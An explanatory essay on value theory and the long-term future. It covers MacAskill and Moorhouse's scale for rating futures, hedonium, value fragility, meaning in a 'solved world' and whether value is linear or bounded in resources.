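# What a good long-term future would be and how to recognize one

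## What is being asked when we ask how good the long-term future could be?

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes one state of affairs better than another. Philosophers usually apply it to lives, policies or societies of a familiar size, but a few have recently asked how good the whole future of civilization could be if humanity survives the next century or so. A civilization could last for millions of years, grow richer than anyone can now imagine and satisfy nearly everyone living in it, yet still achieve only a small part of what it could have. Its members might never notice if, for example, they were wrong about which beings deserve moral concern, or had settled early on a narrow idea of happiness and stopped questioning it.

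Progress in AI has made the question more pressing, because people now alive may have to make some of the choices that decide the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians checked it by computer within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). AI is also speeding up AI development. Earlier that month the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Forecasts of how soon AI will take over human work still differ by a decade or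 more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly much sooner (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

The companies trying to build human-level AI have said little about the society they expect to result. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill complained that they offer no picture of how people would live decently beside trillions of AI beings. He said that he, too, has "no clue what that good society looks like."

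People have long drawn such pictures, and the usual word for them began as a pun. In 1516 the English lawyer and statesman Thomas More published *Utopia*, a Latin account of an imaginary island and its laws. The name combines the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place", so it means "no place", but it sounds just like *eutopia*, which would mean "good place" (Interesting Literature, *The Curious Literary Origins of the Word 'Utopia'*, 2025). The four editions that More had a hand in, from 1516 to 1518, all opened with a short poem that made the pun hard to miss. In it, the island claims to outdo Plato's ideal city and to deserve the name "Eutopie" (translated in The Open Utopia, *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*). The poet signs as Anemolius, roughly "the windy one", and may have been More himself.

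The spelling "eutopia" has come back into use. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) uses "utopia" in its everyday sense of a future that is perfect, unique and probably unattainable. He uses "eutopia" for a very good future that need not be any of these things, and the term doesn't imply a blueprint.

### A scale for futures

To argue about how far a future falls short, one needs some way of measuring the gap, and nobody has a natural unit of goodness for civilizations. Moorhouse and MacAskill get around this with gambles, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series. They first fix two points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. A best feasible future has value 1. Any other future *F* then gets its number from a comparison:

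The value of a future *F*, written *v*(*F*), is the probability *p* at which getting *F* for certain is as good as a gamble with chance *p* of a best feasible future and chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

Suppose someone compares a guaranteed future, in which humanity stays in the solar system, ends its wars, cures its diseases and lives comfortably for a billion years, with gambles between the best feasible future, valued at 1, and extinction, valued at 0. The guaranteed future seems plainly better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future, but a gamble with a 60% chance seems better than the guaranteed future. If the person's preference switches at 30%, the comfortable future is worth 0.3, because that is the expected value of the gamble (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0). For this person, the step from comfort to the best feasible future (0.7) is more than twice as large as the step from extinction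 to comfort (0.3), which most people would not have said before doing the exercise.

A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. The comfortable billion years meet neither threshold. The thresholds are only for convenience. A rise from 10% to 20% is worth the same as a rise from 45% to 55%, although only the second crosses one.

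MacAskill and Moorhouse define the "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, not as the best imaginable. The percentile is based on the probabilities of an observer far better informed than anyone today, though still ignorant of how chaotic processes will turn out. If the benchmark came from each reader's present beliefs, no reader could discover that they had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. And if it rose whenever prospects improved, an action that made every possible future better would seem to achieve nothing.

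The scale also runs below zero, for futures worse than extinction. Suppose certain extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best future and a chance 1 − *p* of a terrible one. The terrible future then has value −*p*/(1 − *p*). For example, someone who would need a 50% chance of the best future to find the gamble as good as extinction values the terrible future at −1, while someone who would need a 90% chance values it at −9.

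A low positive score measures how far a future falls short of the best feasible one, not how life in it feels. One comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would be barren or hollow. The present world with all harm and pain removed, which would still contain real joy, might score no higher than that.

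The scale lets us compare efforts to prevent catastrophe with efforts to improve the future that follows if we avoid it. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future will be worth 0.1 on average if it does. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the surviving futures all the way to 1 adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising them from 0.1 to 0.125 would match removing the risk completely. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but they measure only how much there is to gain, not how easily anyone could gain it. He thinks the strongest argument against his position concerns how easily the gains could be achieved. The comparison also depends mostly on the 0.1 estimate, which is far from obvious.

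To test intuitions about that number, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Many people would describe something like this if asked to imagine an ideal world. If a good society needs more or less only abundance and personal freedom, common-sense utopia is at least mostly great. "Easygoing" views of value hold that a wide range of futures comes close to the best, while "fussy" views hold that few do. The dispute between them is largely about whether a world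 like common-sense utopia scores above 0.5 or close to 0.

### What the scale takes for granted

Only some rankings can be represented by numbers of this kind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s that any ranking that meets four conditions can be. They had one person's preferences in mind, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the theorem to an impartial ranking of prospects from worse to better. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

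- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Without this there might be no *p* to find.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third outcome is better than a coin toss between B and that same outcome.

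A ranking that meets all four conditions determines the numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, as with temperature scales. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 settles both.

Many people hold views that fail one of these tests. Someone might think that neither a civilization devoted to contemplation nor one devoted to discovery is better, and that they aren't equally good either, since slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. That person rejects completeness. Someone who thinks that no chance of bliss, however high, makes up for the smallest chance of mass torture rejects continuity. The view that tossing a coin for a scarce medicine is better than simply giving it to one of two equally sick patients conflicts with independence. Some philosophers reject the notion of impartial goodness altogether, which would leave nothing to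 rank.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly leave such views aside, without calling them unreasonable. They concede that completeness is a very substantive assumption and that someone should work out what happens without it. The philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement, so dropping the assumption may not rule measurement out entirely. The gap is still more important than its place in the footnotes suggests, because it is natural to think that whole civilizations with different ways of life are incomparable, more so than two medical treatments. Anyone who believes this should treat a figure like 0.3 as shorthand for a rough ordering.

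The scale doesn't presuppose consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcomes. It ranks prospects by which we should hope for, and leaves open whether anyone may choose them. Suppose a guaranteed future is worth 0.4, and the alternative is a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.54 and is the better prospect. It might still be gravely wrong for a government or a company to take it, because the other eight billion people never agreed to the risk. MacAskill also sets aside whether a great future has to come about by a just or legitimate process, which some readers will consider half of the subject.

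In practice, hoping and choosing are hard to separate. A person who recoils from the 60–40 gamble may be objecting to the act of gambling or feeling horror at extinction, and neither is a judgment that the sure thing is worth more than 0.54. Gut reactions to such gambles are therefore poor evidence of where a future falls on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly start from a theory of value instead and work out what numbers follow.

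### Theories that supply the numbers

Moral realists and antirealists disagree about whether any one theory is correct. Realism, as MacAskill uses the word, is the view that there are objective facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, and antirealists deny this. MacAskill writes in realist language but thinks most of the discussion still works for antirealists if they replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. That seems right for one person but is less clear for a whole civilization, because two people could reflect ideally and still have different preferences. They would then score the same future differently, with no further fact about which score is right.

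A theory also has to say how the number of lives matters. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level views subtract a positive threshold from each life's wellbeing before adding up the results. Variable-value views combine the total with the average. For example, ten billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 80 units each have a total of 800 billion, while a hundred billion people with 10 units each have a total of 1,000 billion, so the larger population is better on the total view. With a critical level of 5, the figures become 750 billion and 500 billion, so the smaller population is better. It is also better on any variable-value view that gives enough weight to the average. A digital being that is run for one pleasant task and then shut down might have a lifetime wellbeing of 3. Creating it would make the world slightly better on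 the total view, but worse with a critical level of 5.

All of this leaves open what wellbeing is. Hedonists hold that it consists only of good and bad conscious experiences. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, in some suitable sense of wanting. Objective-list theorists hold that things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are also good for a person in themselves.

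At present the choice between these theories makes little practical difference. Money, schooling and health help people on any of them, and the things on the objective lists tend to make people happier as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the theories agree about ordinary cases because philosophers keep the ones that fit common intuitions about those cases. The theories can still disagree widely about unfamiliar cases. For example, a civilization able to design new kinds of minds could make beings that live in unbroken bliss but know nothing, have no friends and never grow. A hedonist might consider that close to the best possible use of a galaxy, while an objective-list theorist might consider it almost a total waste.

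## Does a good civilization need one kind of value or many?

For a hedonist, the value of a future is the pleasure in it minus the pain, so the best civilization is the one that gets the most pleasure out of its matter and energy. One design for a mind probably does this better than any other, so a civilization that could design minds from scratch should repeat that design everywhere it can reach. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, named the result "hedonium" in a 2012 blog post. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources optimized for pleasurable experience. Shulman also named its opposite, dolorium, which would produce as much pain as possible.

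Nobody knows what the best design would look like. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief, simple moment of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube.

### Why the thousandth copy might count as much as the first

Hedonism leads to a universe of copies only if we also assume separability, which means that each region of space and time adds its own value to the total, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Suppose design A uses 1 unit of resources and yields 10 units of value, while design B uses 3 units and yields 24. A civilization with 300 units of resources can build 300 copies of A, worth 3,000, or 100 copies of B, worth 2,400, and every mixture falls in between, so it should build only A. The same reasoning applies whatever A contains. Someone who accepted separability and thought friendship was the only good should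 fill the universe with copies of the most efficient friendship.

Separability is most convincing for pain. If 999 people have already suffered exactly the same burn, the thousandth burn hurts just as much, and few of us would say it matters less. The hedonist asks only that we treat pleasure the same way. The hedonist can also appeal to cosmology, since the universe may be infinite and would then probably contain exact duplicates of everyone on Earth. *Quantity of Experience*, a 2006 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses this possibility to argue that running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience. Otherwise, nobody in a large enough universe could add any happiness or prevent any suffering, because an identical experience would be occurring elsewhere anyway.

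Critics tend to picture hedonium as something like a rat on a drug drip. Its defenders answer that this describes only how it looks from outside, and that it might feel better than the best hour of any human life. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, goes further and ties the concept of intrinsic goodness to how pleasure feels.

In a reply to Shulman, though, Knutsson (2017) points out that hardware built for the largest sum of pleasure need not produce intense pleasure, because an enormous number of faint pleasures might add up to more. He also complains that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is. Without a definition, asking how much energy it takes to produce one is as unclear as asking whether a unit of fear takes more energy than a unit of pride. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But a machine designed to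 produce as many noticeable differences as possible might seem to exploit the definition rather than to be especially happy.

In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, so all of them fall on one scale. This gives hedonists some support, but the case for hedonium also needs quantities that can be added, and a shared scale doesn't guarantee that. Temperatures fall on one scale, for example, but it makes no sense to add the temperatures of two rooms.

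### What a universe of copies would lack

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such a universe would be nearly worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines three minds that have each inherited almost all human values. The first lacks only boredom, so it replays one highly optimized experience forever. The second likes the feelings that humans like but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. The third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky calls value fragile as well as complex because he thinks the loss of one value ruins the future in each case.

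Whether he is right depends on how values combine. Losing one of ten equal values removes a tenth of the total if values add up, but all of it if they multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the multiplying model seriously. Under that model, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short because it scores so badly on diversity.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, tried an even stricter model in *On the fragility of values*. The value of a world, *U*, is the lowest of its scores on a hundred different goods. Forgetting one good can then be disastrous. If an AI's designers forget autonomy, the AI may leave autonomy at zero, which makes *U* zero too. Adding a small irrelevant goal does little harm. Suppose the AI maximizes *W* + *U*, where *W* is an irrelevant goal whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The world it picks must score at least as high on *W* + *U* as the world with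 the highest possible *U*. Since *W* can differ by at most 1 between the two worlds, the AI gives up at most 1 unit of *U*. One commenter objected that a forgotten value may turn up anyway, just as the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide though nobody is trying to maximize it.

If animals evolved boredom because those that tire of the familiar find better things, perhaps any successful intelligence would develop it. Yudkowsky expects most efficient agents to explore only as much as they need to, then repeat the best option they have found. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that plural values help keep an intelligence adaptable in an open-ended and unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate them. This seems right as long as the world stays unpredictable, but a civilization that had learned everything useful would keep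 its variety only if it valued variety for its own sake.

In a series of essays on "Fun Theory" from around the same time, Yudkowsky described what he would want instead. People would keep meeting challenges that teach them something new, grow more capable over time, and run their lives by their own efforts rather than receive everything from a more powerful being.

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that some goods form organic wholes, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He thought that a beautiful object and bare consciousness each have little value alone, but that the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object is one of the best things there is. Derek Parfit suggested something similar about welfare in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Perhaps many pleasures are worthless without knowledge, love or an awareness of beauty, and those things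 are worthless without pleasure, but having both is very good. On this view, Yudkowsky's second and third minds each have one of two things that are valuable only together.

Organic wholes don't rule out copying, however, but only make the thing to copy bigger. If the best whole is a rich life of ninety years, separability implies that we should repeat that exact life, with the same friends and the same jokes. Anyone who wants variety across a civilization has to give up separability and hold that a copy adds less value than something new. Suppose each copy is worth 1% less than the one before. The thousandth is then worth about 1/23,000 as much as the first, and any number of copies together is worth at most 100 times the original.

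Anyone who holds this view has to define what counts as a copy. If two minds that differ by one neuron count as different, an optimizer can satisfy the demand for variety by filling the universe with almost identical minds. If similar minds count as partial copies, then most ordinary human lives are also partial copies to some extent. Anyone who holds this view must also either accept that the thousandth burn matters less than the first or explain why repetition weakens goods but not bads, and there is no obvious explanation.

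### Two worlds with the same amount of pleasure

Imagine two worlds, each with ten billion people who get 100 units of pleasure out of life. In the first, everyone has the same mind and lives exactly the same happy life. In the second, no two people are alike. Some compose, some farm, some study beetles, and they disagree about a great deal. Both worlds contain a trillion units of pleasure, so a hedonist who holds the total view must call them equally good, but many people will still prefer the second.

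The hedonist can try to explain this preference away. We probably imagine the first world from the viewpoint of a visitor, who would soon get bored, whereas its inhabitants never do. Variety is also very useful in the real world because it protects against shared diseases and shared mistakes, and it is hard to ignore those benefits even in a thought experiment that excludes them. Finally, nobody in the first world is worse off than anyone in the second, so the hedonist can argue that the sameness is bad for no one.

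That last reply is risky for a defender of hedonium. Filling the universe with blissful minds makes it better only if creating happy beings is good, and failing to create them wouldn't be bad for anyone either. A hedonist who counts that failure as a loss can't dismiss the loss of variety on the grounds that it isn't bad for anyone.

Some hedonists, such as Bramble (2016), give weight to diversity among a person's pleasures. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains were equally well or badly off, which doesn't require well-being to be a simple sum of pleasures. Valuing diversity within a life helps explain the problem with a mind that repeats one moment forever, but not the problem with the first world, where each person may have a full and varied life but the lives are all alike.

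Equal totals also mean that preferring variety requires no sacrifice of pleasure. If everyone in the second world had 10 fewer units of pleasure, its defenders would have to say that ten billion people should each be less happy so that they can differ from one another. It might be easy to accept a loss of 1 unit and hard to accept a loss of 50, but no available theory specifies how large a loss is acceptable.

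Pummer (2017) raises a related problem for pluralists about welfare, who think that several kinds of thing are good for people. They have to judge lopsided lives, which contain a huge amount of one good and very little of another. If enough knowledge can outweigh any amount of agony, someone in constant torment could be doing well if they knew enough. Pluralists can avoid this by capping how much knowledge can add to welfare, but that puts an odd limit on how good a life can be. They can also let welfare jump at some point, but then a trivial difference between two lives matters enormously. Pluralists about civilizations have the same three options, with similar drawbacks.

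### Goods that may benefit nobody

Some proposed goods might matter even if they make no one better off. To check, we can imagine removing one without changing anyone's welfare and ask whether the world is worse. The answer depends on what welfare is. An objective-list theorist counts knowledge and friendship as part of welfare, so removing them while keeping welfare the same requires giving people some other good to compensate. It is simpler to hold everyone's experiences fixed, as a hedonist would.

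The philosopher Thomas Hurka would say that a civilization whose deepest physics is false lacks something important, even if its machines work, its people feel that they understand the universe and nobody will ever find the mistake. As a perfectionist, he thinks the good consists in developing what is central to human nature, including the capacity to know. In *Perfectionism* (1993) he values knowledge partly for its structure, so one law that explains a thousand facts is worth more than a thousand unconnected facts. A false theory gives only the feeling of such knowledge. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by twenty-five Fields Medal winners published by Tao (2026), likewise calls solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for the understanding that mathematicians want.

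People can also feel a sense of achievement without achieving anything. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real work. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. His answer shows that he wants more than the feeling, but not that the world would be worse if everyone took the pills. Hurka's account does imply that it would be worse. For him, achievement is good because it is difficult and takes skill, even when the goal is trivial, as in chess or mountaineering.

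In 1903 Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he had come to doubt that anything could be good in itself without some consciousness. Parfit made a more durable claim about beauty that people do experience. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he considered the view that a change is for the worse if it destroys the best things in life, even if it brings a greater net benefit to the people it affects. His example was a gradual slide from a world with Mozart to a much more populous one with only muzak and potatoes. On this view, no quantity of small pleasures makes up for losing Mozart, so a universe of hedonium that felt only faint pleasure would be a disaster.

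Diversity does fairly well on the test, because many of us think the world of the ten billion identical people is missing something, even though they lack nothing they could notice. But nobody thinks new kinds of torture would improve a world. Diversity seems to add value only to things that are already good, so it looks more like a feature of organic wholes than a separate good.

The test doesn't work for equality of welfare, because nobody can change how equal people's welfare is without changing someone's welfare. W. D. Ross avoided this problem for justice in *The Right and the Good* (1930) by keeping only the totals fixed. He compared two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second it is the reverse. The first seems better to most people, and a simple sum can't explain why. Equality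 of status is easier to isolate, because two groups could be equally happy while one owned the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this possibility for digital beings, who might enjoy their lives and want to do their work. Even if they did, owning them might still be wrong.

Suppose everyone's friends became flawless actors who felt nothing for them. Nobody's experience would change, but most people would think something terrible had happened. It is natural to say that it happened to the people with false friends. If so, relationships are part of individual welfare, hedonism is an incomplete account of welfare, and relationships don't need to be counted as a further good alongside it.

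The value of cultural continuity is harder to attribute to any particular person. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live out their full lives, but that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after they do. He argues that many projects would then seem pointless, including some that were never going to be finished in one lifetime, such as the search for a cure for cancer. Much the same would happen if everyone became infertile, although nobody would die early. What we value now therefore depends on strangers who will live after us. But the thought experiment works only because people know what is coming, and that knowledge changes their experiences.

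Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) gives a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Humanity has unusual capacities, such as complex language and abstract thought, and Frick holds that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as a species might be. This is a reason to want humanity to continue, but not to want as many people as possible. If equally happy creatures with none of those capacities replaced humanity, total welfare would be the same, but on Frick's view something valuable would be lost.

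Untouched nature might have this kind of value too. In a 1973 paper, Richard Routley imagined a "last man" who alone survives a catastrophe and destroys every living thing around him before he dies. Most people think he does wrong, though no human being is left to suffer for it. But wild animals also have welfare, and much of it is bad. McCluskey's 2024 *Book review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* quotes a footnote in which an advanced civilization arrives on Earth and insists on preserving the ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including its predators, psychopaths among them. Lifeless places avoid this problem because nothing there can suffer. On some environmentalist views, most of the reachable universe should stay a nature preserve forever, but on views that prize flourishing lives, that would waste almost everything.

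Toby Ord adds the virtues of a civilization as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), he treats humanity as a single agent that can be prudent or reckless, patient or impatient, and compares it today to an adolescent with dangerous new powers. If two civilizations had identical histories of welfare, but one survived by being careful and the other by luck, we would admire the careful one more and trust it more with the next danger. It is doubtful, though, that its history would be better. Of all the goods on this list, these virtues seem to depend most on their usefulness for their value.

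### What remains to do when machines can do everything

Several of these goods come from effort, and a very advanced civilization might not need any effort. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks what gives life meaning in a "solved world". Scott Alexander's *Book Review* calls earlier utopias "shallow" because they still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better, whereas a deep utopia no longer has these problems.

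In a review, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, people have no practical reason to do anything themselves. They don't need to exercise, because tiny robots condition their bodies while they sleep, or to study, because AI edits knowledge straight into their brains.

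Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks life could be full of pleasure and beauty beyond anything we know, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. On some theories, such a life would still lack meaning, because a meaningful life involves producing something of value. Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in a deep utopia could do better than we can. Hammerton thinks this leaves the main question open, because Bostrom never says how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

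Critics have since disagreed about how much there is to lose. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that the existence of capable AI would undermine the value of human work, even if people kept doing it. It also rejects the "utopia of games" that the philosophers Bernard Suits and John Danaher recommend, and concludes that we have some reason to slow AI down. In *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) similarly thinks medical benefits can't address people's fear of losing agency and purpose. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman describes his own dread and says he grew up valuing hard work and achievement.

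Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is much less worried. He says that only a minority find their work meaningful, that particular meanings are constantly replaced by new ones, and that many people might be happier with an improved version of village life. He may well be right about most people, but scientists and artists who lose the chance to contribute are losing one of the goods that pluralists care about, even if they later find other things to enjoy. Hurka's view of achievement falls between the two camps. A hard game would still be worth playing well, but a discovery that a machine could have made in a second would no longer be a contribution to other people.

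Some things stay scarce even when technology can make anything. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which not everyone can do. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about worlds that are merely dull, and quotes the writer Clara Collier on the duke of Saint-Simon, who lived amid plays, operas and great wealth at Louis XIV's court at Versailles. By Collier's account, he spent most of his life arguing about heraldic emblems and who could wear which hat in front of a duke.

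## Is a near-best future a small target or a large one?

People who disagree about what makes a civilization good can still ask how many of humanity's possible futures would achieve most of that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to reach. A skilled crew might find even a small island, but *No Easy Eutopia* is mostly about the island's size.

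To measure it, they suppose that humanity survives and that future people try no harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes simply because those outcomes are best. Future people may still want comfort, knowledge and a good life for their children. A view of value is fussy if a future it rates as mostly great is very unlikely under those conditions, with a chance of less than 1%, say. The higher the chance, the more easygoing the view. A fussy view doesn't imply that the future will go badly, because later generations may try much harder than we do.

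The test requires a probability for each way the future could go, and nobody has those probabilities. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the whole series, objects that no one is very sure what the world will look like after human-level AI arrives. This uncertainty matters less here than one might expect, because many of the futures differ by factors of billions or more.

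### When twice the resources can do twice as much good

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort views by how the maximum value a civilization can achieve grows with its resources (matter, energy, space and time). On a linear view, it grows in proportion, so a civilization with twice the resources could achieve twice the value. Hedonism combined with the total view is the standard example. On a bounded view, value cannot exceed a fixed limit. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because anyone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. Such views are also even fussier than linear ones.

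A civilization starting from Earth could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the best achievable value, unless someone else put the other galaxies to very good use. Common-sense utopia, which needs only one of about 10^22 reachable stars, would achieve far less.

A large civilization can also fall short if it uses resources inefficiently. If it uses a share *s* of the resources, with an average efficiency *e* compared with the best possible use, it scores about *s* × *e*. Using 70% of everything at 70% efficiency gives 0.49, just below the threshold for a mostly-great future. How hard it is to do better depends on how many uses of resources come close to the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very few do, because value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed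 distribution, in which a few cases lie far above the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow distributions like this.

Some of their evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are all much alike, so if they produce such differences, minds of other designs might produce far greater ones.

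The survey measures intensity, though, which isn't the same as value, and it doesn't show how far below the peak future people would end up if they just designed pleasant lives for themselves. For people who are unsure, Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if there is a 10% chance that the best uses of resources are a million times better than ordinary ones, then they are at least 100,000 times better in expectation. So a lot may be at stake, but someone who is 90% sure that the tail is thin should still think that efficiency probably isn't the main obstacle.

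Linearity is hard to avoid by changing the theory of value. Even average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing regardless of size, may not avoid it. In a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill pointed out that some possible being might have wellbeing that grows in proportion to its resources, perhaps because more resources let it live longer. The best way to raise the average would then be to give that being all the resources.

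### Putting a ceiling on value

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think that value is bounded. A simple formula shows how a bound might work. Let one unit of good be the amount in a common-sense utopia around one star, and let the value of *x* units be

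*v*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*).

On this view, one unit is worth 0.5, ten units are worth 0.91, and no amount is worth as much as 1. A common-sense utopia is already mostly great, so the view seems easygoing, meaning that a mostly great future is a large target.

We still have to decide whose goods *x* includes. It seems natural to include everything in the universe. But the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and it probably contains a huge number of other civilizations. If they have *B* units of good and humanity adds *r*, then humanity's contribution to the value of the universe is

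*v*(*B* + *r*) − *v*(*B*) = *r* / ((1 + *B*)(1 + *B* + *r*)) ≈ *r* / (1 + *B*)² when *r* is much smaller than *B*.

Since *B* is fixed, the contribution is almost proportional to *r*. If *B* is a million, one unit of good adds about one trillionth and ten units add about ten trillionths. Only proportions matter on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, so if *B* is large enough, common-sense utopia again scores only about one part in 10^22. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view that bounds the value of the whole universe is linear in practice, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough interval.

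Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove related results in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, showing that, under certain circumstances, many theories on which the value of a world isn't a simple sum agree in practice with some theory on which it is. Average utilitarianism illustrates how this can happen. If a million people have an average wellbeing of 10, adding ten people with a wellbeing of 12 raises the average by about 0.00002, and adding twenty raises it by almost exactly twice as much.

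But the interval has to be small compared with the scale over which the curve bends, and being a small part of the universe doesn't guarantee that. Suppose instead that *v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*). Then the good elsewhere shrinks every human contribution by the same factor, e^(−*B*), so their proportions don't change. Common-sense utopia still achieves about 63% of what humanity could, however much good there is elsewhere. A bound on the value of the universe therefore makes many views linear in practice, but not all.

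### Counting only the difference humanity makes

The more direct way to get an easygoing view is to put the limit on the difference that humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere, but this can favor a policy with a worse prospect for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Policy A adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Policy B adds 21 units if the rest of the universe has none and 1 unit if it has 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11. Policy B offers the better prospect for the universe, since 11 beats 10 and 21 beats 20, with the same probabilities. But if we apply the first formula to humanity's difference alone, A scores 0.91 and B averages only 0.73, so the formula favors A, which violates stochastic dominance.

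Someone who accepts this must also decide how to combine goods with bads, such as lives full of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad to one that has 5 units of good and no bads. We can count goods and bads separately, applying the curve to each and then adding the results, or jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the curve. If bads follow the same curve below zero, so that *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*), the two methods give the following scores.

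| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Counted separately | *v*(10) + *v*(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | *v*(5) = 0.83 |
| Counted jointly | *v*(10 − 1) = *v*(9) = 0.90 | *v*(5) = 0.83 |

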